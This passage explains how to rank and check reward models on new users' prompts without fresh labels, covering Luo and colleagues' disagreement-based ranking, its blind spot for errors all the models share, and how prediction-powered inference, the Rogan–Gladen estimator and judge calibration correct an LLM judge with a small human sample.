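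Luo and colleagues plot this ranking beside the one from RewardBench 2, an ordinary labelled benchmark, and describe the changes as substantial, but they don't give a single number for them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, matching the judge's preference on 91.6% of its selected comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, much lower than its rank on RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same V2 series had the best pairwise accuracy in Zhou and Li's tests, so a reward model's rank evidently depends a lot on how researchers pick the comparisons.

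Where two reward models prefer opposite replies, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average over all models should be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%. If all ten models improved equally, the average on newly selected disagreements would still be about 50%. The method can therefore rank reward models, but it can't estimate how accurate any of them is on users' prompts, so the last model's 24.9% should not be read as its accuracy.

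It also misses errors that the reward models share. If every reward model scores the softened reply far above the blunt one on prompts from a society that wants the blunt one, the discrepancy is close to zero and the comparison never reaches the judge. Even if it did, a model judge might also choose the softened reply. The three researchers' votes show that they found the judge's choices reasonable, but not that those choices match what people in other societies want.

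Scoring the replies and selecting the comparisons require no labels, but judging the comparisons produces them. Claude's choices are pseudo-labels, while the three researchers' votes are new human labels. A developer who stops before the judging still has a list of contentious prompts, which is a good place to look for details the models misread.

The selected comparisons may also be useful for training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, labelled by the judge, and its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. But they compared it only with the model before fine-tuning, so 4,500 comparisons chosen at random might have helped just as much.

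### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

For the two opposed societies, 20 new human labels can distinguish a model with 75% accuracy from one with 25% accuracy, which no amount of unlabelled data could do. If the developer picks 20 new comparisons at random and asks people from the right society to judge them, a model with 75% accuracy will get at least 11 right about 99% of the time. A model with 25% accuracy will almost never do so. This requires new labels, but it is the cheapest way to check the assumption behind reusing old ones.

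Twenty labels still leave a margin of error of about 19 points around an accuracy of 75%. A model judge can narrow the margin by labelling thousands of comparisons, provided that the developer corrects for its mistakes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways to do this. One is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to measure how much the judge's figure is off on average:

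estimated accuracy = agreement with the judge on the large set − (agreement with the judge − agreement with people, on the human sample)

In an invented example, a reward model agrees with the judge on 72% of 10,000 new comparisons. People and the judge both label a separate random sample of 200. On that sample, the reward model agrees with the judge 74% of the time and with people 63% of the time, so the judge's labels overstate its accuracy by 11 points. The corrected estimate for the new comparisons is 72 − 11 = 61%.

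The Rogan–Gladen estimator is an older method from medical testing. It uses the human sample to estimate how often the judge confirms the reward model's correct choices and how often it rejects the incorrect ones. It then uses these rates to estimate the reward model's accuracy from the 72%. Here, the judge confirms 122 of the 126 correct choices and rejects 48 of the 74 incorrect ones. The table applies the formulas of Chen and colleagues to these numbers.

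| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 0.9 points, ignoring the judge's mistakes |
| 200 human labels alone | 63% | 6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | 7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61% | 5.2 points |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 62% | 5.0 points |

The judge's own figure is about ten points too high, although it looks the most precise. Prediction-powered inference reduces the margin as much as about 130 extra human labels would. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than the human labels alone, because it divides by a number that gets smaller as the judge gets worse, which magnifies random errors. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

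Here, the tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 (ignore the judge) and 1 (the standard correction). This weighting matters more when the judge is poor, because without it the judge's contribution can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

#### Several judges

A developer could also combine several judges. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* against keeping only the most accurate ones. Once labels have shown that a judge is right only 30% of the time, its votes can be reversed, which makes it as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time. On RewardBench, 104 judges calibrated with 75 labels predicted the answers as well as the five best judges did with more than 300 labels.

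That saving looks too large to be reliable. Li measures the predictions by log loss, under which every wrong choice has a loss of at least 0.69. On JudgeBench, another benchmark, a majority vote of the judges was right 70.4% of the time. After calibration, its log loss was 0.023, which implies that at most about 3% of its choices were wrong. Adjusting the confidence of a simple vote should not remove nearly all of its errors. Perhaps most of the correct answers have the same code in the data, so calibration could learn the code instead of how far to trust the judges. Someone should repeat the test with balanced labels before developers plan a budget around 75.

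#### Which prompts and which people

Chen and colleagues' correction works only if the human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the new comparisons. The contentious comparisons that Luo and colleagues select are unsuitable, because the judge's error rate on them may be very different from its usual rate.

An overall correction can also hide a topic where the judge is much worse. If the developer divides the 10,000 comparisons and 200 human labels equally among ten topics, each topic has 20 labels and a margin of error of about 16 points. This is precise enough to detect a topic where preferences have mostly reversed, but not one where accuracy has fallen from 75% to 65%.

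The labels also have to come from people like the new users. If the developer asks the original annotators to judge the 200 comparisons, the corrected figure will estimate how well the model predicts the original annotators' judgments on new prompts. In the shared cultural error example, that figure would be 75%, while the new users would agree with the model 45% of the time.
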